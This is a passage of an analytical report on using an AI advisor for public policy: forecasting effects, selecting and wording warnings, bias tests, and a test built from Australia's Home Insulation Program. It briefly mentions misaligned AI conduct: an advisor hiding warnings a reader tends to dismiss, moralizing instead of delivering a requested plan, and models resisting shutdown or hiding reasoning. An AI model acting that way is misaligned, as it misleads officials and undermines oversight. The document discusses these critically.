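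The paper's main claim is that models struggle when a finding contradicts intuition. On the three-answer questions, thinking step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points for obvious findings but only 13.8 for counter-intuitive ones.

The overall results do not fit that claim well. On questions with three answer choices, models correctly answered 68.2% of the obvious ones and 69% of the counter-intuitive ones. GPT-5.2, the best model, reached 94.5% on the counter-intuitive ones. The other 14 were yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer was always no, so the 98.7% accuracy on them may partly reflect a tendency to answer no.

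With the better prompts, the models did worse on counter-intuitive questions. When they thought step by step, they got 84% of these right and, by subtraction, about 97% of the rest. But only eight of the three-answer questions were counter-intuitive, and two of those lowered the average most. Across all prompts, the models scored 39% on the question about day-care fines and 38% on the one about American concealed-handgun laws. They averaged about 79% on the other six, better than on the obvious questions. Researchers still dispute what the handgun laws did, as the paper acknowledges.

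The labels are also uncertain, because people may differ on which findings are counter-intuitive. Three annotators predicted the findings without seeing the answers, and their agreement was only fair (0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

The wording of the questions may explain some of the errors. The questions were about what would have happened without the policy, so a model had to work out the policy's effect and then reverse it. For the day-care fines, the right answer was that lateness would have decreased. A model would answer "increase" if it wrongly predicted that fines reduce lateness, or if it correctly predicted that they increase lateness but failed to reverse the effect. Thinking step by step may have helped so much, even on obvious findings, because it gives a model room to make the reversal.

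The evidence therefore doesn't show that models fail on surprising findings in general. It also doesn't show that models can foresee such findings, because the paper uses studies deliberately chosen to be well known enough to be in the training data.

### How the question changes the answer

The differences between prompts are large, and most are easy to act on. An advisor should work through causes and alternative explanations before answering. It probably shouldn't be told that it is an expert, since 65% of the errors under that prompt were answers of "no significant change". The expert role seems to have made models more cautious.

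Asking an AI advisor the same question again does little to check its estimate, because it can give a consistent answer that is wrong. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy from 79.6% to only 80.5%, because the models tended to repeat the same mistakes. When Vivalt ran identical requests twice, the two sets of forecasts had an average correlation of 97%.

Vivalt also tried asking models to start from relevant literature or to consider a mixture of scenarios, and neither prompt improved accuracy across the models. The models were already set to reason at length before answering, so they may have been doing much of this without being asked. That could explain why these prompts didn't bring the gains seen from structured reasoning.

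The prompt with the false claim is the most relevant to an advisor whose client already favours an answer. Yanjie He calls the claim a consensus, although the prompt attributes it only to "some analysts". The claim still cut accuracy on the three-answer questions from 72% to 34%, about the same as guessing. Part of the drop may be because the prompt was confusing. The model was asked whether it agreed, but had to answer "increase", "decrease" or "no significant change".

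Better models seem to resist such claims more. GPT-5.2 averaged 94.3% correct on the three-answer questions across all five prompts, so it must have got at least 71% right even under the false claim. An official who writes, "Our consultants agree that damp won't be a problem," still risks getting a wrong answer.

### Simulating the people affected

A model can also predict a policy's effects by role-playing the people subject to it. Researchers give the model a profile, such as a 39-year-old man with a college education, then show it a leaflet or an offer and record its response. They simulate a trial by repeating this for thousands of profiles, with and without the leaflet or offer.

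*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts, but they were systematically too large. On 15 very large studies that tested many treatments at once, the correlation was lower, though comparable to that of experts' pooled forecasts. So simulated people can help rank leaflets, but they are a poor guide to how large the best leaflet's effect will be.

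Later studies are less encouraging. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) describes using LLMs to simulate 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on 11 ways of encouraging action on climate change. The simulated answers had errors only 7% larger than those of simple regressions. But the estimated treatment effects were off by about nine percentage points, roughly twice the error of the regressions. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

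The errors were worst for behaviour, which the experiment measured with a task that got real trees planted. Among the real participants, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with effort on the task (0.11), while in the simulations the correlation was 0.39 or more. A model that makes the same mistake about insulation grants would overestimate how likely people who approve of the grants are to apply for one.

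*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) simulated two trials that encouraged people in Ghana and Sweden to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Some models given no data from the trials mispredicted vaccination rates by as much as 75 percentage points. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points among the participants set aside for testing. Of four models trained on related studies, three predicted increases of 45, 20 and 8 points, and one predicted a fall of 5 points.

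Training the models on a pilot consisting of a fifth of each trial brought most of their predicted vaccination rates close to the real ones. Their estimates of the treatments' effects also improved, but mostly reproduced the pilot's results, including its chance errors. In Sweden, the typical error of these estimates was 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 for predicting that no treatment would have any effect. Similarly, a model trained on the region's first 5,000 insulated homes could produce convincing figures for the other 95,000 without adding any information to the results from the first 5,000.

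These failures don't refute Vivalt's results, because the simulations used older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, and asked for individual responses, whereas Vivalt asked for the effect itself. Since the studies differ in both respects, we can't tell which difference matters more. Until someone compares the two methods using the same recent model, an advisor should forecast the effect directly rather than present "interviews" with 1,000 simulated householders as evidence of how many real ones will apply.

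### Agreement with experts

Officials may care less about a model's forecasts than about whether it would recommend what an experienced person would. Le Coz, Liu and colleagues at the United Nations University tested this for homelessness policy in *What Would an LLM Do?* (2025). They wrote 170 scenarios, most of them with GPT-4.1's help, and gave each one four possible policies. They then compared GPT-4.1's first choices with those of one expert in Johannesburg and one in South Bend, Indiana.

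| First choices compared | Ten scenarios about the expert's city | Ten general scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and the Johannesburg expert | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 and the South Bend expert | 60% | 60% |
| The two experts | Not compared | 40% |

Random choices would match 25% of the time. With ten scenarios in each cell, one different answer changes a figure by ten percentage points, so the table can't show that GPT-4.1 is closer to experts than experts are to each other.

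Some of the disagreement was about values. For an open-air drug scene in Johannesburg, the expert's first choice was a surge in policing. GPT-4.1 ranked that last and chose a supervised site for drug use, because it would save more lives. More accurate forecasts might not settle this, since the expert and the model could agree about the effects and still rank the options differently. The model generally favoured immediate physical safety, while the experts more often chose training or community support.

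Agreement also doesn't show accuracy, because nobody knows which choices would have worked. Le Coz and colleagues simulated three Barcelona scenarios, and the policies GPT-4.1 chose met the simulated homeless people's needs somewhat better than the expert's did. But the simulation used another language model to determine how each policy would change those people's behaviour, so the result mainly reflects one model's predictions about another's choices.

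Models do worse on decisions about individuals. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), models ranked people for homelessness services, and their rankings had little or negative correlation with the official scores. The official scores may be wrong too, but an advisor that departs from them should be able to explain why.

### A number, a range or a direction

The advisor should look for trials and evaluations before it estimates a policy's effect. A measured effect of the same policy is usually better than a forecast, and the official can check it. Vivalt recommends forecasts mainly for the many decisions without a trial. The advisor should retrieve the studies, since just prompting a model to think of the literature did not help.

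A study from elsewhere is still only a guide, as the errors in Vivalt's older dataset show, so the advisor should widen the range of its estimate when the place or scale is different. Li and Ji suggest checking a model's estimates against real experiments on similar measures, or against a small pilot if there are none. For insulation, the advisor could first estimate the savings from a scheme that has already published its results, then compare its estimate with them. A close match is only weak evidence of accuracy if the model may remember those results.

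How precise the advisor should be depends on what it found.

| Evidence | What to state | Example from the insulation request |
|---|---|---|
| Good studies of the same measure and outcome, at a similar scale | A central number and an 80% range | Gas saved per home in the first year |
| Related studies, or studies at a different scale | A range, with its source | Extra heating takes back 10–30% of the fuel saving, and more in cold homes |
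| A plausible cause that nobody has measured | A direction | Installers' wages in the next region will probably rise |
| Causes that pull in opposite directions | What to measure | Neighbours' recommendations raise applications, while reports of damp reduce them |

Giving a range also helps officials notice harms that are unlikely but serious. In Vivalt's data, ranking effects by the high end of their range instead of their average changed between 21% and 40% of the effects in the top tenth. An official who sees only the average for each harm could overlook one that would be ruinous at the high end of its range.

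The advisor should make its estimate before it considers what the client hopes to hear. It can rewrite the request as a neutral question, such as "What happens to gas use in homes that receive wall insulation?", and answer it in a separate conversation that doesn't mention the minister's promise. It then records the answer and returns to the original request. If the client has evidence, such as damp surveys from an earlier local scheme, the advisor should use it and say how much it changed the estimate. The client's preference or an appeal to an unnamed consensus should not change the estimate. This method keeps the client's hopes from adding to the model's existing biases, but it doesn't remove those biases.

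### A probability for the insulation request

The advisor could write this about the risk that savings will disappoint:

"There is about an 80% chance that wall insulation will cut gas use by less than 5% in the second year after the work. A study of more than 55,000 homes in England and Wales found a cut of about 7% in the first year and 2.7% in the second. Your homes may differ, and you could check this by comparing meter readings in treated homes with those in similar homes still on the waiting list."

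The 80% is a judgement made up for this example, and another advisor might reasonably say 70% or 90%. A figure like 83.4% would be more precise than one British study can support. The forecast gives a size, a date and a comparison, so anyone can check later whether it came true. One result proves little, but over many forecasts the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between stated probabilities and what happened, can show how accurate the advisor's forecasts are.

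If the official replies that the minister has already promised savings of 20%, the advisor should keep the 80% figure and point out the gap. Meter readings from an earlier scheme in the region would be a good reason to change the figure.

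## Choosing which warnings to give and how to word them

The search for indirect effects produced 13 possible harms for the insulation programme, and the advisor can now estimate a range, or at least a direction, for most of them. It still has to choose which ones to report, because every warning takes attention away from the others. Hospitals have the same problem with software that warns doctors about possible mistakes as they prescribe.

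### Alert fatigue in hospitals

When a doctor orders two drugs that may interact badly, the software shows an alert, which the doctor can accept or override. Doctors override most of these alerts, and override rates have stayed high for 20 years. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research across several health systems in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, with a median of 87%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* covers one hospital, where 92,272 orders set off 7,098 alerts and doctors overrode 92% of them.

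The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see many useless warnings stop paying attention to any of them. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms can make overriding alerts a habit, so doctors also dismiss alerts that could have prevented harm. One large academic hospital's software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review found 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut alerts by 75% and made staff more willing to accept them.

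But a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors ignore warnings. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may be a sound clinical decision or a response to a duplicate message. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied one alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 of 1,243 times, but in 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. Similarly, an official who responds to a warning by hiring more inspectors has made good use of it, even if the target of 100,000 homes stays the same.

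Hospitals have tried sorting alerts into tiers by severity, requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding the serious ones, and using software that learns which alerts each doctor tends to dismiss. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, each has proved feasible, but only in single-site studies. Tiers suit a policy advisor well, but it should not learn which warnings the reader dismisses, because it would then hide the ones an impatient minister least wants to hear.

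A study cited in *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* found that doctors' acceptance rate fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. Suppose an official has a 30% chance of acting on a warning given alone, and each extra warning in the answer multiplies the chance of acting on any one of them by 0.7.

| Warnings in the answer | Chance of acting on each one | Expected number acted on |
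|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 7% | 0.36 |
| 13 | 0.4% | 0.05 |

On these figures, the best number of warnings is three, and giving all 13 does less good than giving one. The best number for policy advice could be quite different, because an alert interrupts a doctor in the middle of a task, while an official can read a report and come back to it later. Visits with many alerts also tend to involve sicker patients, which may explain part of the fall.

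### A rule for selecting harms

An advisor can decide whether a warning is worth its cost by estimating four numbers: the probability of the harm (p), its size (S), the chance that the reader acts on the warning (a), and the share of the harm that acting would avoid (r). It should report the harm if

p × S × a × r > c

where c is the cost in attention.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that bad work will force the region to reinspect and repair finished homes, at a cost of £50 million. There is a 30% chance that a warning would lead the official to hire inspectors early, which would avoid 60% of that cost. The warning is worth 0.1 × £50 million × 0.3 × 0.6 = £900,000.

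Reading one more paragraph costs an official almost nothing, so most of c is the loss of attention to other warnings. If the answer already contains one warning worth V, the new one is worth v, and each loses a share d of its value when they appear together, then

c = d × (V + v)

With d = 0.3 and V = 2, c is 0.87, so the new warning, worth 0.9, is barely worth including. If the existing warning is worth 3 instead, c rises to 1.17 and the new one should go in an annex. But if readers also tire more slowly, so that d is only 0.1, c falls to 0.39 and the new warning should go in the answer. We can't infer d for written policy advice from the hospital studies, so a government that uses an advisor should try different numbers of warnings and see how officials respond.

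The other inputs are also rough, so an advisor shouldn't drop a warning because it scores 0.8 instead of 0.9. The rule is more useful for harms that differ by a factor of ten, as many do. The rule also gives the advisor a reason to improve a warning before dropping it. Suggesting a cheap change to the plan that would prevent the damage raises both a and r.

The term a creates a serious flaw in the rule. An official who never listens has a very low a, so an advisor that applied the rule literally would give the fewest warnings to the people who need them most. It would also learn to warn people less when they are in a hurry. The advisor should therefore estimate a for a conscientious person in the official's job, whatever the tone of the request. Auditors, the next minister and others may also read the advice.

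### When to bend the rule

The advisor should report some harms even when they score badly.

Some harms, such as an installer's death or a species' extinction, can't be corrected later. The probability of a rare disaster is also hard to estimate, so a low score may be wrong. The advisor should therefore report possible deaths and extinctions unless the chance is negligible.

Some harms fall on people who have no part in the decision, such as tenants, installers and households in the next region. They can't object when the official reads the plan. The official also has less reason to act on their behalf, which lowers a and ranks their harms lower on the list. The advisor can correct for this by using the same a as it would for an equal loss to the official's own budget.

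Some laws require officials to consider or avoid an effect, whatever its size. In Britain, for example, the law protects bat roosts, so a crew that seals one may commit an offence. The advisor should name the duty and suggest asking a lawyer.

Nearly every policy affects people who have no part in the decision, so these exceptions could bring back the full list of warnings. The advisor should therefore limit a harm that qualifies only as an exception to one line, and put that line next to the recommendation only if the harm could change the official's decision.

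### How people respond to hedged answers

Some developers attach a general caution to everything to avoid choosing which warnings to give. Research on hedging suggests that this does little good. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided whether to accept an AI model's answers. When the researchers hedged every wrong answer and none of the correct ones, acceptance of the wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct answers hardly changed.

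The results were much weaker when the hedges came from the model's own measure of uncertainty. Only 69% of these hedges were on wrong answers. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for the wrong answers that were hedged, and from 87% to 49% for the correct ones. Acceptance of the wrong answers that the model failed to hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. None of the overall differences between the self-hedged answers and the unhedged ones was statistically significant, and the samples were small (the perfect hedges covered only 36 answers). The rise may be chance, but it fits a reasonable worry that people take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety.

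A hedge is useful if it separates the doubtful parts of an answer from the solid ones. The advisor should attach each hedge to a specific claim, such as an estimate of how often new crews do bad work, and state well-supported claims without hedging. It should also name anything important that it did not check, so that the official doesn't assume it found no problem there.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which access to sources could help people spot wrong answers, but citations could also increase trust when the sources gave weak support. The advisor should therefore say how well each source applies to the region.

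### What a flag should contain

A complete flag has six parts.

| Part | Example | Why the official needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm | Damp and mould in insulated homes | To judge how serious it is |
| The mechanism | New crews hurry and fill walls that face driving rain | To check whether it applies in this region |
| Who bears it | Occupants, especially those with asthma | To know whom to protect and consult |
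| How likely it is | Unknown here; at three bad jobs in ten, 6,000 bad jobs in the first year | To compare it with other risks |
| The early sign | More than one inspected job in ten needs repair | To catch it while most homes are untreated |
| The change to the plan | Leave exposed walls until inspectors have checked the first homes after a winter | To have something to do about it |

Officials often get the first part of a warning and little else, as happened with the rabbits on Macquarie Island. The early sign is useful even when an official rejects the warning, because it gives them a reason to reconsider later without having to admit they were wrong at the start.

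The advisor should put the one or two flags that could change the decision right beside the recommendation. To find them, it can ask whether a sensible official would choose a different option if a given harm were certain. If damp were certain, the official would have reason to choose a staged rollout over the full proposal, so that flag belongs beside the recommendation. A moderate rise in installers' prices probably wouldn't change the choice, so it can go in an annex with the rest.

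### A poor answer and a good one

Here is a poor answer to the request for a plan to insulate 100,000 homes within a year:

> I recommend offering grants that cover most of the cost, funding training for 400 new crews, and running a publicity campaign from the first month. I also recommend paying firms for each completed home to keep the work moving. Like any large programme, this one may have unintended consequences, including supply chain pressures, quality issues, equity concerns and environmental impacts. It will need careful monitoring and stakeholder engagement.

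This answer names four risks, which a careless grader might credit, but its two closing sentences would fit a plan for school meals equally well. It also recommends paying firms per home, which gives crews a reason to hurry, but never connects this with "quality issues". Its worst fault is that it doesn't tell the official that the target is out of reach.

A better answer might begin like this:

> The region can't insulate 100,000 homes in a year. Your 100 crews can treat about 20,000, and new crews need nine months of training, so even with 400 more you would reach about 40,000. I recommend training 100 new crews, treating 25,000 homes this year, and deciding about the rest after the first winter. Two risks affect that decision. The first is that installers could die in roof spaces with live wiring. Four died in Australia's 2009 programme, and at the same rate there would be roughly a 30%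 chance of at least one death in insulating 100,000 homes. An electrician should check the wiring and switch off the power before anyone enters a roof, and if anyone reports a shock or a near miss, that firm's work should stop the same day. The second risk is that new crews may leave homes damp, which is worst for people with asthma, because crews in a hurry may fill walls that face driving rain. I don't know how often this will happen here. If three in ten of their jobs are bad, training 400 new crews would lead to 6,000 bad jobs this year, and training 100 would lead to 1,500. I recommend starting with lofts and sheltered walls, inspecting 500 of the new crews' first homes straight away and again after the winter, and pausing if more than one in ten needs repair. Besides lowering bills, insulation should reduce illness by making homes warmer, even where families use some of the saving to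 heat more rooms. If the minister has already announced 100,000 homes, you can keep that number and finish later. The full plan follows, with the other 11 risks in an annex.

The recommendation comes first because the official asked for a plan, and each of the two warnings comes with a change the official can make. An equally cautious advisor could have listed all 13 risks first and put the plan on the third page, but the official might have stopped reading before then.

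### Hirschman's objection

A model that looks for side effects may give opponents of reform a ready supply of arguments. The economist Albert O. Hirschman described such arguments in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He found the same three claims in the opposition to each of the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state. The perversity claim is that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. The futility claim is that it will change nothing. The jeopardy claim is that it will endanger something valuable that society has already achieved. Hirschman thought these claims were simplistic and cut off debate.

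All three correspond to effects the advisor looks for. Perversity is a backfire, futility is an offset about as large as the gain, and jeopardy is a side harm. An opponent of the insulation programme could say it will fill homes with mould, that families will burn the savings on extra heating, and that it will ruin a respectable trade.

Hirschman found matching habits among reformers, who tend to assume that all reforms help one another, that disaster will follow unless the government acts immediately, and that history is on their side. A supporter of the programme might argue that it will create jobs, cut bills and reduce emissions all at once, that any delay would be unforgivable, and that every region will have to do it eventually. The advisor has to examine these claims just as closely. Hirschman advised weighing the dangers of both action and inaction, and remembering that the worst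 does not always happen.

His criticism doesn't show that the harms are rare. The arsenic in Bangladesh's wells was real, however often people have used similar warnings in bad faith. Many warnings may have been false alarms while many real harms were missed. No one has a reliable count of how often policies backfire, partly because so few evaluations record side effects.

The best protection is to require evidence of the mechanism and its size. "Families will just turn up the heating" is a claim of futility, and research on the rebound effect supports only a weaker version. The advisor should ask for more evidence when someone predicts a backfire, because rebound alone can't cause one. Somebody who predicts that insulation will make people sicker has to describe a separate path to illness, such as damp, and estimate roughly how many homes it would affect. The advisor should apply the same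 standard to its own warnings and to claims that delay would be disastrous.

### A test of even-handedness

An advisor could follow these rules and still apply them more strictly to one side. Three comparisons can reveal this.

In the simplest test, a tester submits the same proposal several times in the name of a left-wing minister and several times in the name of a right-wing one. The flags, their probabilities and the recommendation should vary no more between the two ministers than they do when the tester repeats an identical request. AlgorithmWatch's two emails about AI regulation failed a similar test, but they differed in the sender's opinion as well as the party.

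Another comparison uses opposite proposals, such as introducing and abolishing a licence for installers. The answers should mirror each other, though the number of flags may differ because one proposal may be more dangerous. If the advisor lists "fewer untrained workers in roof spaces" as a benefit of introducing the licence, it should list "more untrained workers in roof spaces" as a harm of abolishing it. If it lists paperwork and higher prices as harms of introducing the licence, it should list less paperwork and lower prices as benefits of abolishing it. The match won't be perfect, because firms that have already paid for training lose something when the licence goes, and some good habits may outlast it. A tester should look for large effects that appear in only one answer and have no such explanation.

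| Pair of requests | Possible sign of bias |
|---|---|
| Raise a fuel tax; cut it by the same amount | The advisor discusses lost investment under the rise but not lost revenue under the cut |
| Ban gas boilers in new homes; repeal the ban | It counts builders' costs under the ban but ignores air quality under the repeal |
| Start insulation grants; leave insulation to the market | It gives detailed harms for the grants and one vague line for cold homes |

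The last pair also guards against favouring the status quo.

Stratil and colleagues built their list of categories for consequences in general, so an advisor can also use it to look for unexpected benefits, such as fewer hospital visits by people who now live in warm homes. A benefit should meet the same standard as a harm before the advisor reports it. An advisor that reports only harms will make every intervention look worse than it is, including the repeal of a useful rule.

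An AI advisor can treat two proposals equally without giving the same amount of space to warnings about each. If good studies show that one proposal is risky and the other is safe, giving each three warnings would mislead the official. A tester therefore needs to compare the warnings with what experts found, as well as with one another.

### What AI companies ask of their models

Of the guidelines AI companies have published for their models, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers this subject in the most detail. Under the October 2025 edition, a model should describe the possible side effects of its advice, especially those the request doesn't clearly imply. If there are many, it should put the key points first and offer the details on request. The *Model Spec* also treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a form of lying.

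Users and developers can switch off these requirements, but only with an explicit instruction. If an official doesn't mention risks or writes in a hurry, the model should still point out important side effects. A ministry could tell its chatbot to leave out all warnings, and the officials using it might never know, so governments should publish the standing instructions they give to such tools.

The Model Spec asks a model to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the user does, and more so when the stakes are high. It ranks confident answers above hedged ones when they are right, and below them when they are wrong. By default, though, a model should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. This is sensible for casual questions but awkward for policy advice, where "might" could mean 5% or 50%. Officials who want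 probabilities should ask for them, or the government can build the request into the advisor's instructions.

The Model Spec also includes a sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. The answer lists the benefits, then warns of "unintended economic consequences" such as capital flight. This is fair, but a tester would also have to ask about cutting those taxes to find out whether a model is even-handed.

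If a conversation seems to be working against the user's long-term goals, OpenAI asks the model to say so briefly and then respect the user's decision. An official who has read the warnings about the insulation proposal and still wants all of it should therefore get a complete and competent plan. The advisor should not repeat its objections in every message, but it should raise them again if something changes, for example if inspection results are bad. The electrical checks should stay in the plan because they protect installers, who had no say in the decision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a related example about a request for a tobacco company's business plan, and classes opening with ethical questions instead of the plan as a violation.

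In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The company wants Claude to speak frankly and to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them." An advisor with these aims has reason to volunteer an unwelcome warning and then leave the decision to the official. When priorities conflict, avoiding harm and being honest generally come before being helpful.

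Microsoft's 37-page draft code, published in September 2026, centres instead on human control and is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The rule against hiding reasoning could help with the choice of warnings, because a reviewer who can read the advisor's reasoning can see which harms it considered but left out.

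These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models' actual behaviour can differ. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Anthropic gives a similar caution about Claude. Before relying on a model for advice, a government should test whether the model volunteers the right warnings.

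## Building a test from retrospectives on past policies

To find out whether an advisor volunteers the right warnings, a tester needs policies whose effects are known. The tester gives the advisor the original request and the evidence officials had at the time, then compares its warnings with what happened. The tester learns what happened from retrospectives, meaning the inquiries, audits and evaluations that experts write after a policy has run.

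| Retrospective | Who writes it | What it records well | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public inquiry | A judge, lawyer or panel appointed by the government | Who knew what and when, from documents and sworn evidence | Policies that went well |
| National audit report | Auditors independent of the department | Spending, management and results against targets | Whether the policy's aims were wise |
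| Development bank evaluation | Usually the project's staff, with checks by the bank's own evaluators | Results of ordinary projects, including dull ones | Effects for which nobody set a target |
| Systematic review | Researchers who combine many studies | The usual size of an effect | What officials knew, and who warned them |
| Post-implementation review | Usually the department that made the rule | Costs and benefits against the original forecast | Faults that would embarrass the department |

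Governments seldom order an inquiry into a success, so a test built only from inquiries would consist almost entirely of failures. Audits and evaluations cover ordinary programmes too, but they often miss side effects, as the search of USAID's reports showed. A tester should therefore use at least two kinds of retrospective for each case and check whether one relied on the other. For example, the Australian Public Service Commission's *Learning from Failure*, Peter Shergold's 2015 review of large government programmes, took account of an earlier Royal Commission, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews.

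### The case record

For each policy, the tester writes a record with five parts:

1. **The request as it stood.** This includes the deadline and any instructions the officials received. If the original mentioned risks, the tester also needs a version without that sentence, to get an uncued answer.
2. **The evidence available on the decision date.** Every document must carry a date on or before that day.
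3. **The harms later documented.** Each entry gives the size of the harm, who bore it and the source. The record should list the benefits too.
4. **The causes.** Where experts disagree, the record gives each explanation.
5. **Who had warned.** Each warning needs a dated document, and the list should include warnings that turned out to be wrong.

The advisor sees only the request and the evidence. If the evidence contains an official's memo about fires, the advisor can repeat it, so the tester should run the case without such memos to test whether the advisor can foresee the harm, and again with them to test whether it notices the relevant page in a long file.

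Many policies also have more than one decision date. A government may announce a programme in February, settle its rules in April and start paying in July, and each date needs its own set of evidence.

### Australia's Home Insulation Program

In February 2009, during the global financial crisis, the Australian government announced that it would pay to insulate the ceilings of more than two million homes. Its first aim was to create jobs quickly, and its second was to save energy. *Best Laid Plans* (Padula, 2017), a teaching case that draws on the Royal Commission, reports that officials were told to include a risk assessment in their design but not to consult the industry. A tester would need to remove the risk assessment instruction to create a version that doesn't prompt the advisor to consider risk.

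At first, householders paid for the work and claimed the money back. From 1 July the government paid installers directly, with no limit on how many claims each could make. The Australian National Audit Office found that the industry grew from about 200 firms to 10,834 registered ones, and that peak demand was almost two and a half times what was expected. The government closed the programme on 19 February 2010, after crews had insulated about 1.1 million roofs.

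Three installers died by electrocution and one of heat exhaustion. A Senate committee report (Parliament of Australia, 2010) also linked the programme to 174 house fires by mid-June 2010. The auditors reported that 29% of 13,808 inspected roofs had some fault, ranging from poor workmanship to serious danger, and that investigators had identified about 4,000 potential cases of fraud. They put the cost of safety inspections and repairs at 424 million Australian dollars. They estimated that the programme did create 6,000 to 10,000 jobs, though these ended sooner than planned.

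Some of these figures lack a baseline. Independent Australia's *HIP Royal Commission submission part 5*, which defends the programme, points out that nobody knows how many insulation installers died before 2009. Four deaths in 1.1 million homes might therefore be a higher or lower rate than before. Even without a baseline, a coroner was able to trace three of the electrocutions to particular causes.

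### What people could have known

An advisor working on 3 February 2009, the day of the announcement, could have found one strong warning in New Zealand, which had banned metal staples for fixing foil insulation in 2007 after people died while installing it under their floors. Foil conducts electricity, so a staple driven through a live cable can electrify the whole sheet.

By 30 June, the day before the main phase, officials had received much more information. *Findings of Inquest* (Barnes, 2013), by the state coroner who investigated the three deaths in Queensland, sets out the sequence. On 18 February, a manufacturer's representative told officials about the New Zealand electrocutions, and most of those present recommended compulsory training. On 3 April, a technical workshop warned of "a high likelihood of catastrophic consequences (death or serious injury)" and called for a risk assessment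 of the installation process. The coroner found no evidence that anyone carried out the assessment.

The officials discounted the New Zealand deaths because they believed the victims were untrained householders, whereas Australia's installers would be trained and supervised. Around April, however, the government decided that only supervisors needed the training, because it wanted people in work quickly. It never defined supervision, and some supervisors were not on site. The officials' assumption no longer held, so they should have reconsidered the warning. An advisor can help by recording the reason for dismissing a risk, so that somebody reconsiders the risk if that reason stops being true.

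Minter Ellison's *Risk Register* (2009), dated 9 April, gave poor installation the top score of 5 for both likelihood and consequence, and listed house fires under it. But it also rated the planned precautions "strong" and the remaining risk tolerable. None of the registers the coroner saw specifically addressed installers' safety. The consultant in charge told him that she did not consider it a risk to the Commonwealth (the federal government), and accepted that fires were listed because people might sue. This is a good reason to ask who bears each harm, since a list of risks to the client can leave out a worker's death.

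The record for 30 June 2009 might classify the harms like this:

| Later harm | Evidence by 30 June 2009 | Knowable? |
|---|---|---|
| Electrocutions | New Zealand's deaths and the April workshop | Yes, including a likely cause |
| Death from heat | Common knowledge of Australian roofs in summer | Yes, as a possibility |
| House fires | Warnings from the electrical trade; the consultants' register | Yes, and officials knew |
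| Poor workmanship | State agencies warned in April about unskilled labour | The direction, but not the 29% |
| Fraud | The consultants' register | The direction, but not the number of cases |
| Wide use of foil | New Zealand's programme excluded it, but Queensland's inspectors had never seen it used this way | Partly |
| Demand at two and a half times the forecast | None in the main retrospectives | A surge, but not its size |

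Two of the three installers electrocuted in Queensland were stapling foil. The third, a 16-year-old, was laying fibreglass when he touched a metal batten that an old screw had made live. A warning about foil alone would not have covered his death, but a warning to switch off the power would have covered all three. Switching off the power still leaves some risk, because in some homes the mains cable crosses the roof space before it reaches the switchboard. It also would not have helped the installer who died of heat exhaustion.

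The department also preferred to spread the work over five years, and the consultants suggested keeping the earlier rebate scheme until the end of September, perhaps with the full programme starting on time only in Sydney and Melbourne. The government rejected the five-year plan because it would not create jobs fast enough. Slower job creation was a real drawback, so a fair test should credit an advisor for working out the slower option without requiring it to recommend exactly five years.

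### Conflicting accounts of the same programme

The retrospectives on this programme disagree in ways that affect what a tester would record. The consultant told the coroner that nobody had raised installers' safety with her as a risk. A year later, according to SafetyAtWorkBlog's *HIP Royal Commission*, the Royal Commission found that the risk of worker deaths had been deliberately dropped from the register. A tester who read only the coroner's findings would have recorded a deliberate omission as an oversight.

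Experts also disagree about blame. Farnsworth (2014) reports in *Royal Commission Says Home Insulation Program Was Poorly Planned And Poorly Implemented* that the Royal Commission listed seven failings, including the relaxed training rules and the federal government's reliance on the states to enforce safety. Menadue argues in *The Royal Commission into the Home Insulation Program* that safety was always the states' responsibility. The coroner mainly blamed federal planning but also criticised Queensland's safety agencies. An advisor could have warned that no agency was checking installers' safety without settling who should do it, so the record can list the missing checks as the cause and leave the blame open.

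Even the dates need checking, because one wrong date can make it look as if a warning was ignored when nobody had mentioned the harm beforehand, or the reverse. The coroner's findings at one point date the announcement of compulsory training to December 2010, ten months after the programme closed, while the auditors say December 2009. SBS reports that an insulation company's director warned the environment minister about fires before the programme was announced, but the letter it describes is dated 4 February, the day after the announcement.

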